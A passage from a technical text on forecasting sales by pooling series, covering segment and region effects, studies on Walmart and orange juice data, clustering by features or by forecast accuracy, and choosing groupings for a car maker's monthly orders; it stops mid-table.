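| Country | 30 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Segment and country | 240 | 12.5 | 150 |

These are averages, and the pools for small countries would be much smaller. Nested labels create fewer pools. In the Walmart data, the three product categories contain seven departments in total, so adding departments to categories gives seven pools, not 21.

The alternative is to use both groupings at once and add their effects, which requires eight segment effects and 30 country effects instead of 240 separate patterns. In the example, the average December index is 116 for estates, 140 for Norway and 110 overall. Adding the two effects gives a prediction of 116 + 140 − 110 = 146 for estates in Norway, compared with an actual figure of 144. Over all nine combinations, the variance left after adding the effects is 6 for the December index, less than the 13 expected from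 chance. For the summer share it is 1.5, so segments differ slightly by country, but typically by only about one percentage point.

Averaging the forecasts of a segment model and a country model halves both effects instead of combining them. If the segment model predicts 116 and the country model 140, their average is 128, far below 144. One solution is to add country as a feature to the segment model and segment as a feature to the country model. A single model with both labels, or a shrinkage model with crossed effects, avoids the problem altogether.

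Crossed pools make sense when separate segment and region effects don't explain how a combination behaves, and the combination has enough data to show this. For example, a country might raise the tax on diesel vans only, causing a December rush for vans but for no other segment. If the forecaster expects such cases but has few series for each, a shrinkage model with an effect for each combination is safer.

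### New products

Labels such as segment and region are the only way to group a product that has not yet gone on sale. Grouping series by seasonality, trend and volatility requires a sales history, with at least a year of data to cover a full seasonal cycle. A company knows a new car's segment and the countries where it will be sold before launch. The forecaster can estimate its seasonal pattern, holiday effects and price response from other cars with the same labels, but the sales level will remain uncertain because products with the same labels differ so much in popularity.

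The segment and region labels fail in different situations. If the company enters Sweden with its existing range, it can use segment effects from other countries but has no Swedish country effect. In the example, the country averages have a standard deviation of 2 points for the summer share and about 26 for the December index, so the forecast of the Swedish summer pattern would be fairly reliable, but the December forecast would be little more than a guess. If the company launches its first electric van, it knows the country effects but has to estimate the segment effect from a broader group, such as all vans.

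### Recurrent networks on 154 pools

Oliveira and Ramos (2023), in *Investigating the Accuracy of Autoregressive Recurrent Networks*, tested how much the choice of label matters on real sales. They grouped the 30,490 bottom-level Walmart series of the M5 competition in nine ways: as a single pool; by state, store, category or department; and by each combination of a place label and a product label. They trained a separate model on each pool, 154 in all.

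The model was DeepAR, a recurrent neural network that Amazon introduced in 2018. It reads a series one day at a time and keeps a running summary of the past. For each future day it produces a probability distribution, draws a value from it and uses that value as the input for the next day. Oliveira and Ramos used the Tweedie distribution, so many of the drawn values are exactly zero, as in real sales.

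They trained on daily sales up to 22 May 2016 and tested on the next 28 days. For each pool, an automatic search tried 50 combinations of settings, such as the number and width of the network's layers, and chose the one with the lowest squared error on the last 28 days of the training period. The table gives the results. MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, is like RMSSE but uses absolute instead of squared errors. The parameter count is the average per network, weighted by the number of series in each network's pool.

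| Pools | Number | Series per pool | Parameters | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all series | 1 | 30,490 | 204,603 | 0.572 | 0.782 |
| State | 3 | 9,147–12,196 | 203,571 | 0.564 | 0.781 |
| Store | 10 | 3,049 | 212,107 | 0.560 | 0.782 |
| Category | 3 | 5,650–14,370 | 296,591 | 0.566 | 0.781 |
| Department | 7 | 1,490–8,230 | 226,679 | 0.559 | 0.781 |
| State and category | 9 | 1,695–5,748 | 168,267 | 0.553 | 0.781 |
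| State and department | 21 | 447–3,292 | 131,080 | 0.551 | 0.781 |
| Store and category | 30 | 565–1,437 | 134,902 | 0.556 | 0.783 |
| Store and department | 70 | 149–823 | 155,903 | 0.554 | 0.784 |
| Average of all nine forecasts | 154 | – | – | 0.558 | 0.776 |
| Separate ARIMA models | 30,490 | 1 | up to 16 | 0.798 | 0.934 |
| Separate exponential smoothing | 30,490 | 1 | up to 14 | 0.808 | 0.929 |

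Any form of sharing was much better than separate models. The separate ARIMA models had a 40% higher MASE and a 19% higher RMSSE than the single shared network. The choice of pools mattered much less. Grouping by place and grouping by product worked about equally well, and the best set of pools improved on the single network by 3.6% on MASE and 0.2% on RMSSE. Averaging all nine forecasts gave the lowest RMSSE.

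Oliveira and Ramos conclude that forecasters face the trade-off described earlier, between the similarity of the series in a pool and the amount of data in it. They cite the lower MASE from 21 pools by state and department than from 30 or 70 smaller pools.

This evidence for the trade-off is thin. The smallest department has 1,490 series, one for each hobby product in each store. One network for the whole department had a MASE of 0.84, while three networks by state and ten by store, each with only 149 series, both averaged 0.80. But the RMSSE was 0.76 in all three cases. The smaller pools may therefore have improved the MASE by lowering the forecasts, which reduces the absolute error on slow sellers, rather than by estimating average sales more accurately. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without figures for forecast bias.

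The network sizes are also inconclusive. Oliveira and Ramos expected more similar series to need simpler models, and the average network did shrink from 204,603 parameters for the single pool to 131,080 for the pools by state and department, but it grew again for the smallest pools. Among the ten store pools for hobby products, each with 565 series, the search selected 2,203 parameters for one and 240,523 for another. Differences that large between such similar pools probably reflect luck in the search more than the complexity of the data. Dividing the data also increased the total amount of tuning, since the 70 smallest pools received 3,500 trials between them and the single network received 50.

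The comparison also lacks random pools of the same sizes, which Montero-Manso and Hyndman found often beat a single linear model. It covers only one 28-day period, and Ma and Fildes found that the ranking of methods on these data can change from one period to the next.

For monthly sales, the lower limit on pool size will be much higher than these results suggest. The smallest Walmart pools had 149 series with 1,941 days each, or about 289,000 observations. The same number of series with two years of monthly data would have only 3,576 observations.

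### One model per product or one for all products

A product's sales in different places also form a natural pool. In *Local vs. Global Models for Hierarchical Forecasting*, Zhao and Abolghasemi (2024) built 14 series for each of the 3,049 Walmart products, covering its total sales, its sales in three states and its sales in ten stores. They trained a separate LightGBM model for each series, one for the 14 series of each product, and one for all 42,686 series. The inputs were the previous 61 days of sales. The table gives the MASE over the last 28 days, before reconciliation.

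| Model | Product, all stores | Product in a state | Product in a store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate exponential smoothing | 2.61 | 1.21 | 1.04 |
| Separate ARIMA | 1.32 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| LightGBM, one per series | 1.33 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| LightGBM, one per product | 1.16 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| LightGBM, one for all | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The single model was the best for product totals but the worst of the three LightGBM versions for single stores, where even separate models beat it. Zhao and Abolghasemi suggest that it responds mainly to large values. This fits their training setup, since the Tweedie loss gives more weight to high-volume rows and the training table mixed totals for all ten stores with slow-moving items in individual stores. The model also had no product label, price or calendar, so it could distinguish products only by their recent sales. When Ma and Fildes gave their models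 information on prices and events, and trained them only on single products in single stores, one model for everything was slightly better than smaller pools. The advantage of product pools in the 2024 study probably depends on how little information the single model had about each series.

The product models' weakness at the top of the hierarchy was also easy to reduce by adding up their store forecasts, which gave a MASE of 0.87 for product totals, compared with 1.16 when they forecast the totals directly. In a rank-based test, the shared models were clearly better than the separate ones for single stores but only marginally better at the higher levels. Since the average errors at the top still differ so much, a minority of products with very large errors probably accounts for much of the gap.

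### Price and promotion effects by store

Forecasters often have even less evidence about price than about seasons, because a product whose price has hardly changed provides almost no information about how buyers respond. AI Singapore's *Estimating Product-Level Price Elasticities Using Hierarchical Bayesian* (2025) uses this as its main argument for sharing price effects between products. An elasticity is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. If a product has had few price changes, a separate regression estimates its elasticity with a large standard error. Retailers also have to choose whether to share price effects between areas, since sales in rich and poor areas may respond differently to a discount.

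In *Hierarchical Bayes Models for Micro-Marketing Strategies*, an early version of *Creating Micro-Marketing Pricing Strategies Using Supermarket Scanner Data* (1997), Montgomery compared the options for orange juice in 83 stores of the Chicago chain Dominick's. He modelled the logarithm of each product's weekly sales using promotions and the prices of all twelve products, which required 192 coefficients per store. He fitted the models to about 60 weeks of data and tested them on the next 60.

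In his hierarchical model, each store's coefficients come from a distribution whose centre is predicted using eleven facts about the area, such as house values, the share of residents over 60 and the distance to the nearest warehouse store. This replaces a region label with measured characteristics, so the estimates for a store in a wealthy suburb can draw on data from similar suburbs elsewhere in the city. He also used the same facts to sort the stores into three clusters and fitted one model to each cluster.

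| Model | Squared error, fitted weeks | Squared error, later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each store | 0.153 | 0.424 |
| Three clusters of stores | – | 0.383 |
| One model for all stores | – | 0.380 |
| Hierarchical, moderate shrinkage | 0.162 | 0.351 |
| Hierarchical, strong shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.324 |

The clusters were no better than a single model, while strong shrinkage reduced the error by a further 15%. Montgomery tried several strengths of shrinkage on the same later weeks, so the best result is slightly optimistic, but moderate shrinkage also beat every alternative. Part of the gain probably came from differences in sales levels between stores rather than from price. His single model gave all stores the same coefficients, including the level of sales, and he found that levels varied a great deal.

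Aschersleben and Steiner (2024), in *Dynamic pricing using flexible heterogeneous sales response models*, avoided this problem by letting every model estimate a level for each store. They used orange juice sales from 81 stores in one chain and fitted a model for each of eight brands, with price and promotion effects either common to all stores or specific to each. In the most flexible version, common effects gave a lower squared error than store-specific effects for six of the eight brands. For one brand, Citrus Hill, store-specific effects raised the typical error from 86 to 107 units. Where store-specific effects helped, they reduced the error by about 2% at most.

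Price effects did differ between stores. For the Minute Maid brand, the 80% intervals for the price effect did not overlap in 21% of all pairs of stores. Estimating these differences apparently added about as much error as it removed. The squared-error measure also penalizes models for uncertainty in their coefficients, which puts store-specific effects at a disadvantage.

Store-specific effects did better than common effects for all eight brands on the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the full predicted distribution of sales with actual sales. Common effects scored between 3.5% and 17% worse. Store-specific effects may therefore help a planner who sets safety stock from the range of possible sales more than one who needs only the average. However, Aschersleben and Steiner held out randomly chosen weeks instead of the latest ones, so their test measures how well the models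 fill gaps in past sales, not how well they forecast.

Earlier studies also found little benefit. *Estimating the SCAN\*PRO model of store sales* (Andrews, Currim and colleagues, 2008) tested a widely used promotion model on Dutch shampoo sales and in an extensive simulation. Allowing price and promotion effects to differ between stores did not make the elasticities more accurate and improved forecasts only modestly. *A comparison of sales response predictions from demand models* (Andrews, Currim and Leeflang) found in simulations that models allowing for differences between customers mostly predicted the response to promotions no better than one common model.

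A retailer that wants to set different prices in different stores still needs store-specific estimates, however little they improve accuracy. Montgomery calculated that such prices could raise expected operating profit by 25%, though this figure comes from his model, not from a store trial.

Retailers often set prices by zone, but a company should test its zones against one common price response before using them as regional pools. In *Modeling price response from retail sales*, Weber and Steiner (2021) compared one large chain's price zones with several other ways of representing differences between stores. For most brands, the zone model predicted sales considerably worse than the best alternative, and for many brands a single set of effects fitted as well as more complex models.

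## Grouping by sales behaviour

The labels in a company's records can be a poor guide to how its products sell. A garden department may sell barbecues, which peak in June, and artificial trees, which peak in December. A forecaster can instead group products by the pattern of their past sales, which would put barbecues with sun cream and artificial trees with wrapping paper.

### The group seasonal index

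The oldest method of this kind, the group seasonal index, shares only the seasonal pattern and takes the level from the item itself. Suppose an item sells 12 units a year, two of them in December. It averages one sale a month, so its own December index is 2.0. Its group sells 12,000 units a year, or 1,000 in an average month, and 1,500 in December, so the group's index is 1.5. The forecast for next December is 1 × 2.0 = 2 units with the item's own index and 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units with the group's.

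The item's own index depends on only two sales. If its true index were 1.5, it would still sell two or more units in December about 45% of the time. The standard error is about 1.15 for the item's index and 0.04 for the group's. However, the item's true peak may be sharper or flatter than its group's, and more data for the group would not remove the error this causes. With 12 sales in one year, the group index has a smaller expected squared error than the item's own index if the item's true December index is between 0.69 and 3.0. For an item that sells 1,200 a year, that range narrows to 1.39 to 1.62.

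In general, the group index is better when the squared difference between the item's true index and the group's is smaller than the chance variance of the item's own index. That variance is roughly σ²/(rμ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise in monthly sales, μ is average monthly sales and r is the number of years of data. The group index therefore suits noisy, slow-selling items with short histories. The condition for a mean has the same form: sharing is better if τ² is smaller than σ²/n.

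Chen and Boylan (2007), in *Use of individual and group seasonal indices in subaggregate demand forecasting*, derived rules for choosing between individual and group seasonal indices. They found that an item's own index is also biased, lying too far from 1 on average. With one year of monthly data and σ² and μ both equal to 1, a true index of 1.5 would be estimated at 1.54 on average, a small bias next to the standard error of about 1. In their simulations, applying the rules item by item gave better forecasts than using one method for every item. They later reported in *Empirical evidence on individual, group and shrinkage seasonal indices* that group indices also beat individual ones on real data.

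A forecaster can calculate the group index from the group's total sales or by averaging the items' own indices. Suppose a best-seller sells 1,200 units a year and 100 in December, an index of 1.0, and the only other item in the group is the slow seller with an index of 2.0. Using total sales gives a group index of 1.01, which the best-seller determines almost entirely. Averaging gives 1.5, because half the weight goes to the slow seller, whose index is based on two sales.

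Neither version works if the items peak in different months. If barbecues have an index of 1.5 in June and 0.5 in December, and artificial trees the reverse, the average index is 1.0 in both months and the group appears to have no seasonality. *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (2026) reports this failure in a study of automatic warnings about falling sales. Indices calculated separately for each series avoided it but needed 30 months of history, compared with 18 for pooled indices. The separate indices worked well on long, stable tourism series but much less well on Walmart sales, where seasonal patterns drift and histories are shorter.

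The items in a group must therefore peak in the same months. Boylan, Chen and colleagues (2014) showed in *Formation of Seasonal Groups and Application of Seasonal Indices* that a forecaster can use mean squared error as the criterion both to form such groups and to forecast. They formed the groups with k-means, which is also the usual algorithm for grouping series by other kinds of behaviour.

### From features to clusters

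To group series by more than their seasonal pattern, the forecaster first describes each one with a list of numbers called features. Common features are seasonal strength (the share of variation in sales that repeats every year), trend, volatility and the share of periods without sales. Godahewa and colleagues used fifteen in *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting*, including sudden shifts in level and the number of times a series crosses its midpoint. The forecaster should calculate the features from the training period only, because otherwise the clusters would contain information about the sales to be forecast.

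The next step is to standardise the features. K-means compares series by the squared distance between their features, so a feature with large numbers can determine the clusters on its own. The table shows three invented products.

| Product | Average monthly sales | Seasonal strength | Months without sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun cream | 900 | 0.85 | 0% |
| Barbecue | 150 | 0.80 | 0% |
| Door handle | 160 | 0.15 | 30% |

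On the raw numbers, the barbecue is much closer to the door handle than to the sun cream, because the barbecue and the door handle differ by only ten units in average sales. Standardising a feature means subtracting its average over all series and dividing by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 500 units, 0.25 and 20 percentage points, the barbecue's squared distance after standardising is 2.29 to the sun cream and 9.01 to the door handle. Almost all of the 2.29 comes from the difference in sales volume. A forecaster who divides each series by its own average before training can leave volume out of the grouping.

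Including several related features gives the property they share too much weight. For example, the share of zeros, the average inter-demand interval and the longest run of zeros all measure sparsity, so using all three would count it three times. Principal component analysis avoids this by replacing the features with the few uncorrelated combinations of them that vary most. A forecaster with four or five distinct features rarely needs this step, and it can do harm if what varies most is noise.

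K-means then places a chosen number of centres among the series, assigns each series to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until no series changes cluster. The result depends on the random starting positions, so forecasters usually run the algorithm several times and keep the run with the tightest clusters.

Many forecasters choose the number of clusters with the elbow method. They plot the total squared distance between the series and their cluster centres against the number of clusters, and pick the point where the curve flattens. But the distance keeps falling as clusters are added even if the data are pure noise, and the tightest clusters don't necessarily give the best forecasts. It is more direct to compare forecast errors on a validation period for several numbers of clusters. The exact number may matter little. In *Time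 series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models*, López-Oriona, Montero-Manso and Vilar (2023) simulated series from three different processes and used forecast errors to choose the number of clusters. This gave three clusters in only 38% of trials and four to six in most of the others, but the average errors with four to six clusters were at most about 2% higher than with three.

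Finally, the forecaster trains one model on each cluster, or adds the clusters as a group effect in a shrinkage model.

### Comparing features or curves

A forecaster can also skip the features and compare the sales curves themselves. The simplest distance between two curves is the sum of the squared differences between their values on the same dates. Dynamic time warping first stretches or compresses parts of one curve so that its peaks line up with the other's.

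The two approaches can group series differently. Barbecues and artificial trees may have the same seasonal strength, trend and volatility, so a typical feature list would group them, while a month-by-month comparison would separate them. Dynamic time warping may also group them, because it is designed to ignore differences in timing. For sales that follow the calendar, the forecaster should compare curves without warping or include the twelve monthly indices among the features. The choice matters most when the group shares a seasonal index. A machine-learning model that uses sales in the same month last year can handle different peak months within one pool, as long as those sales are not mostly noise.

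Features are easier to interpret than curves and less sensitive to gaps in the data. Comparing them also takes much less computation. Measuring the distance between every pair of the 30,490 bottom-level Walmart series would take 465 million comparisons, while k-means compares each series only with the cluster centres. Curves of slow sellers are hard to compare directly, because two items that each sell in two months a year will rarely sell in the same months, even if their true patterns are identical.

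### Clusters built from noise

Features that summarise a series still carry its noise. Suppose a forecaster measures seasonal strength as the share of the variance in monthly sales explained by the twelve calendar-month averages. With two years of data, the measure averages 0.48 for a series with no seasonality, because each calendar-month average comes from only two values and follows them closely. It also varies widely by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.14.

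If the true monthly averages have a standard deviation of 20%, the expected value rises to about 0.90 for a car that sells 100 a month, which is easy to distinguish from 0.48. For a car that sells three a month, it rises only to about 0.54. Clustering slow sellers by this feature would mostly group them by chance, and clustering slow and fast sellers together would partly group them by volume.

Clusters built from noisy features can be worse than no clusters, even when real groups exist. Suppose half of a company's series truly sell eight units a month and half sell twelve, so the between-series variance is 4, and monthly sales have a variance of 16 within each series, as in the earlier example. With two months of data, splitting the series into two clusters at an average of ten would put 24% of them in the wrong one. The cluster averages would be 7.2 and 12.8, further apart than the true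 means, because many series are in their cluster by chance. Using these averages as estimates gives an expected squared error of 6.0, compared with 4 for a single mean and 2.67 for shrinking each series' own average towards that mean. With twelve months of data, only 4% of the series are in the wrong cluster and the error from clustering falls to 0.68, below the 1.00 for shrinkage.

The simulations by López-Oriona and colleagues show how much history feature-based clusters need. The adjusted Rand index measures agreement between the clusters and the three true groups, and is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random clusters. With 50 series in each group, the index was 0.08 at 20 observations, 0.31 at 100 and 0.73 at 400, or 33 years of monthly data. More series didn't help, because each series' features stayed just as noisy. The simulated series had no zeros and no seasonality, so the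 figures apply only roughly to sales.

Clusters based on the coefficients of separate models did even worse at 20 observations, with an index of 0.03. Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung (2025) propose this kind of clustering for linear models and neural networks in *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting*, which argues that the clustering method should match the forecasting model. It may work for their electricity data, but a sparse sales series has too little data to estimate the coefficients. For decision trees, they propose weighting each feature by its importance in a shared model. This second method is more promising for sparse sales because the weights come from all the series together, although the features remain noisy.

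A forecaster can check for this problem by clustering the series twice, using a different year of data each time. If many series change clusters, the clusters reflect chance more than behaviour.

### More stable groups for sparse series

One remedy is to cluster at a higher level of the sales hierarchy. An estate car that sells three a month in each of 30 countries sells 90 a month in total, enough to measure its seasonal strength fairly well from two years of sales. The forecaster clusters the totals and assigns all 30 country series to their variant's cluster. This hides any difference between countries, but the forecaster can cluster the countries separately, as Nahrendorf and colleagues did for the German car maker.

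Long and colleagues also forecast at the higher level. They train a shared model on the totals of related products and split its forecasts top-down among the products. Their result on the Walmart data would have ranked in the top 50 of the M5 competition. But every product then gets the same seasonal pattern as its total.

Another remedy is to group series by the four demand classes, which requires only two numbers per series. Long and colleagues train a separate model for each class, partly because different loss functions suit different classes. They also evaluate the classes separately, because smooth and erratic series would otherwise dominate a scaled error measure, and intermittent and lumpy series would dominate a percentage error.

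Demand classes are stable for most series but not for those near a cut-off. A series that truly sells in 75% of months has an average inter-demand interval (ADI) of 1.33, just above the cut-off of 1.32. Over two years, its measured ADI has a 42% chance of falling below the cut-off, so two separate two-year histories would place it in different classes almost half the time. A sensible rule is to reclassify a series only when it clearly crosses the cut-off. The classes also don't capture seasonality, since barbecues and artificial trees may both be erratic but peak in different seasons. They can help the forecaster choose a loss function, but they won't improve the estimate of a seasonal pattern.

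As a last resort, a forecaster can use segment and region labels, which don't depend on noisy sales. Labels can be combined with clusters by grouping the series that have enough data by behaviour, then assigning each sparse series to the most common cluster in its segment. If most estate cars belong to a cluster with a spring peak, a new estate variant would start in that cluster.

### Tests of feature-based clusters

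Feature-based clustering assumes that a shared model learns better from series with similar features. *Measuring time series heterogeneity for global learning* (Sonnleitner, 2025) tested this assumption for 13 features using LightGBM models. Training one model on even a fairly small number of series lowered the error by 8% to 13% compared with separate models, and adding more series brought diminishing gains. Variation in some features within the pool had a significant effect, which was harmful for some and helpful for others. A tree model may benefit from varied examples, for instance because it cannot forecast values outside the range it has seen. Standard clustering groups series that are similar on every feature at once, so it can remove useful variation.

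Godahewa and colleagues ran a broader test on eight data sets, including tourism, electricity use and hospital products, with a linear model and two kinds of neural network. For each model type they compared an unclustered model with three kinds of clusters, based on series features, on curve shape (measured with dynamic time warping), or on random assignment. They also tested averaging the forecasts from six clusterings, with two to seven clusters, so that no forecast depended on a single cluster assignment.

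The table shows how often each approach beat the unclustered model in the 24 combinations of model and data set. It also gives the linear model's symmetric percentage error on two of the data sets, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value.

| Pools | Better than no clusters, out of 24 | Tourism, quarterly | Hospital products, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clusters | – | 15.86 | 17.56 |
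| Features, one clustering | 13 | 15.34 | 17.82 |
| Features, average of six | 20 | 15.16 | 17.43 |
| Curve shape, average of six | 17 | 15.59 | 17.87 |
| Random, one division | 11 | 15.85 | 17.62 |
| Random, average of six | 16 | 15.79 | 17.59 |

A single feature-based clustering did little better than chance. Averaging over six clusterings was much more reliable, and the average over feature-based clusterings beat the average over random ones in 22 of the 24 cases, so grouping similar series did help. Averaging alone does not explain the gain. For the neural networks, Godahewa and colleagues also averaged five copies of the unclustered model that differed only in their random starting values, and the feature-based average beat this in 11 of 16 cases. Clustering by features and by curve shape worked about equally well, with features ahead in 13 of the 24 cases.

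Many of the differences are small, however. The hospital series, which count patients for medical products, are the closest of the eight data sets to sparse sales. On these series, the feature-based average improved on the unclustered linear model by only 0.7%. None of the data sets contains retail sales, and every hospital series has 72 months of history.

Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, found that clustering can improve forecasts of totals while making forecasts of single series worse. They forecast hourly electricity demand at more than 100 substations of one American utility, using k-means to divide the substations into three groups by eleven features and training a separate model on each group. Compared with one model for all the substations, the separate models reduced the root mean squared error for the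 utility's total demand by 5%, but raised the scaled squared error for single substations from 0.67 to 0.74. They attribute the higher substation error to overfitting in the smaller pools, and suggest that the separate models' errors partly cancel out in the total. The substations had three years of hourly training data, so the risk of overfitting would be much greater with 24 months of sales. Ma and Fildes found a similar trade-off for recursive forecasts on the Walmart data.

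### Clustering by forecast accuracy

López-Oriona and colleagues use forecast errors to form clusters. They first divide the series at random into a chosen number of groups and train a shared model on each. Then they move each series to the group whose model forecasts it best, retrain the models, and repeat until the groups stop changing. Two series end up together if the same model forecasts both best, regardless of their features.

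In the simulations, this method found the true groups much more accurately than grouping by features did. With 50 series per group, its adjusted Rand index was 0.61 at 20 observations and 0.98 at 50, compared with 0.08 and 0.20 for features. With five series per group, it was 0.35 at 20 observations. More series help because they improve the shared models that the method uses for comparison.

The method did less well on real data, although it still helped in most cases. On 1,428 monthly series from a forecasting competition, its mean absolute scaled error was 0.591, compared with 0.623 for feature-based clusters and 0.642 for a single model. On two of three tourism data sets, neither kind of cluster gave a real improvement, and both did worse than random groups. López-Oriona and colleagues suggest that the series behaved differently in the test period than before it.

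These gains are also somewhat overstated, because the researchers reported each method's error using the number of clusters and past observations that worked best on the test data. One cluster was among the options, so the method could not do worse than a single shared model with the best number of past observations.

Sparse series add another risk, because a forecaster may have only a few months of errors on which to base each assignment. A model may have the lowest error over six months by chance. If the models are flexible, the forecaster should also use errors from months that the models did not train on. In one of the simulations with 100 observations and five series per group, doing so lowered the Rand index from 0.93 to 0.74 because it left less data for training.

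Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues (2026) added two safeguards in *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*. They pull each cluster's model towards a shared model for all series, which is a form of shrinkage. If a cluster's model still does not beat the shared model on a validation period, the series in that cluster use the shared model.

They tested the method on road traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area, treating each of 180 days as one unit. With seven clusters, it reduced the squared error of forecasts five minutes ahead by 18% compared with a single model. Clusters based on averages and standard deviations reduced the error by 11% and random clusters by 8%, so nearly half the gain could have come from having several models. With two feature-based clusters, the safeguard sent 71% of the days back to the shared model. Each day had readings from 325 sensors every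 five minutes, far more data than a sales series has, but a company could apply the same safeguard to sales.

The method can also assign a new product to a cluster once it has some sales. The forecaster checks which cluster's model best predicts the product's first few months of sales, and uses the shared model if no cluster's model beats it.

### Clustering before shrinkage

Cohen and colleagues (2022) proposed using statistical tests to decide how much to pool across products. According to *Mostly Beneficial Clustering* (Li, Peng and Rong, 2023), the method tests whether to estimate a quantity from each product alone, from a cluster or from all products together. Products estimated together all get the same value.

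This approach works poorly for sparse sales because the tests rarely detect differences. Suppose one item sold 12 units last year and another sold 20. With Poisson sales, the difference of eight has a standard error of √32 ≈ 5.7, so a test would not reject the hypothesis that both sell equally well, even though the second sold two thirds more. Shrinkage avoids this problem because it doesn't require a yes-or-no decision about whether the items differ.

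Li and colleagues therefore cluster the series first and then shrink each one towards its cluster's average. They prove that, with many series and clusters known in advance, such as product labels, shrinking within clusters always beats shrinking towards the overall average. Finding the clusters from the sales data uses up some of that data, and the method then helps only when the clusters are far enough apart.

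In the earlier example with a monthly variance of 16, clustering beats shrinkage towards the overall average only when the groups are far apart. Suppose the forecaster has two months of data, and uses the first to assign each series to one of two clusters and the second to estimate the series' mean. If the true means of the two groups are four units apart, the expected squared error is 2.81, compared with 2.67 for shrinking both months towards the overall average. At eight units apart, clustering is still slightly worse (5.57 against 5.33). At sixteen units, which is four times the standard deviation of a single month's sales, it is much better (4.20 against 7.11).

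Li and colleagues tested their method on stocking decisions, in which a shop chooses how many units to order before it knows demand. On real data, clustering before shrinkage beat shrinkage alone, especially with many products and few observations for each. It also beat the method of Cohen and colleagues. Li and colleagues measured the distance between products in two ways, by average sales and by the quantile of sales that determines the best order. The quantile is more relevant to the decision, but it didn't necessarily give better clusters, because an average is easier to estimate from a few observations. A forecaster with sparse data should likewise prefer a few features that are easy to estimate, such as the share of zeros, over a long list of more specific ones.

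## Choosing the pools, with a car maker's sales as the example

A company can group its series by segment, country, sales behaviour or a combination of these, and no grouping has been the best in every test. A forecaster can choose for one company by training models under each grouping and comparing their errors on past months. A grouping is worth keeping if it reduces the errors enough to justify the extra models.

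### Selection as an optimisation problem

A grouping divides all the series into pools. Grouping by market, for example, gives one pool per country. For each candidate grouping, the forecaster trains one model per pool and measures each series' error by rolling-origin validation, which repeatedly forecasts a past period using only earlier data. With three years of data, the models could forecast months 25 to 30 from the first 24 months, then months 31 to 36 from the first 30. The series' loss under that grouping is the average of the two errors. The change due to pooling is this loss minus the loss of a separate model for the same series, so it is negative when pooling helps.

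The invented figures below give this change for three series and two groupings.

| Series | By segment | By market |
|---|---|---|
| Estate, Portugal | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| City car, Norway | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Convertible, Spain | −0.20 | −0.15 |

The segment models suit the estate and the convertible better, and the market models suit the city car better. A forecaster who cared only about these losses would keep both groupings. But each grouping adds models to train, store and check, so the forecaster adds a penalty for each grouping and looks for the set of groupings with the lowest sum of losses and penalties. Each series then uses the remaining grouping that suits it best.

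| Groupings kept | Sum of losses | Total at a cost of 0.12 each | Total at a cost of 0.25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (separate models) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Segment | −0.55 | −0.43 | −0.30 |
| Market | −0.50 | −0.38 | −0.25 |
| Both | −0.75 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

Adding the market models to the segment models lowers the total loss by 0.20, all of it from the city car, so the market models are worth keeping only if the penalty for a grouping is less than 0.20. Keeping both groupings is therefore best at a penalty of 0.12, and segment alone is best at 0.25. If the penalty were more than 0.55, the forecaster would do better with separate models for all three series.

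In general, the forecaster chooses the set S of groupings that minimises

Σᵢ min(Lᵢg for g in S) + λ Σ(κg for g in S),

where Lᵢg is the loss of series i under grouping g, κg is the cost of that grouping and λ is the weight on costs. Separate models are always available at no cost. Operations researchers know this as the facility location problem, in which a company decides which warehouses to open and supplies each customer from the cheapest open one. With ten candidate groupings there are only 1,024 possible sets, and a computer can check them all in a moment. Almost all the work lies in training the models that supply the losses.

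The forecaster can also apply the penalty to each pool separately. In the example, the company could then keep the Norwegian model for the city car and drop the models for Portugal and Spain. This reduces the number of models, but each decision then depends on fewer series and is more likely to reflect chance.

The best grouping also depends on the algorithm. López-Oriona and colleagues found that more complex shared models generally lead to fewer clusters, because one model can cover several patterns. Groupings chosen with a linear model may therefore be too fine for boosted trees.

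### The car maker's data

In November 2025, Nahrendorf and colleagues applied this kind of selection to the monthly orders of a German premium car maker. The M5 winner had averaged forecasts from three fixed groupings, and Nahrendorf's team replaced these with groupings chosen from the data.

The data cover one brand over twelve years, with 501 product types (car variants) in 23 markets. The company sold only some variants in each market, so there are 4,386 series out of a possible 11,523. They contain about 190,000 observations, an average of 43 months per series. The series are short because the company adds and drops variants, and a whole product line typically lasts only five to seven years.

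Since none of the series is intermittent or lumpy, every one had orders in at least three quarters of its months. That is surprising for single variants in single markets, and the company's records may leave out some months without orders. Either way, the results may not carry over to series that are mostly zeros.

Nahrendorf and colleagues forecast six months ahead with LightGBM models. They used years 9 to 11 for validation and year 12 for the final test, which had seven forecast windows, running from months 1 to 6 through to months 7 to 12. Neighbouring windows share five of their six months, so the seven windows provide little more evidence than two separate tests would.

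For each month ahead, the models used 40 inputs from a long list that included past orders, dealer stock, prices, sales targets, economic data and visits to the company's online car configurator. One input was a variant's age multiplied by its recent orders, which let a model distinguish a new variant from an old one selling at the same rate. Body type, fuel type and market cluster were also on the list, so even a single model for all series could tell these groups apart.

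### Clustering the markets

One candidate grouping clustered markets by sales behaviour. Nahrendorf and colleagues added up all orders in each market, which gave 23 series. They calculated 783 features for each series, standardised them and reduced them to 16 principal components. They then used k-means to divide the markets into five clusters of 2, 9, 1, 1 and 10 markets.

Using 783 features to describe 23 markets is excessive. Twenty-three points can vary in at most 22 independent directions, however many features there are. If the features were pure noise, it would take about 21 components to capture 95% of the variation. The real features needed 16, so they contain some structure, but much of the distance between markets could still be chance. Two of the five clusters each contain only one market, so their models have the same training data as the models for those markets.

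To check the clusters, they trained a LightGBM model on each one and measured the total forecast bias, presumably in cars.

| Pools | Forecast bias in the test year |
|---|---|
| Clusters based on features | 6,056 |
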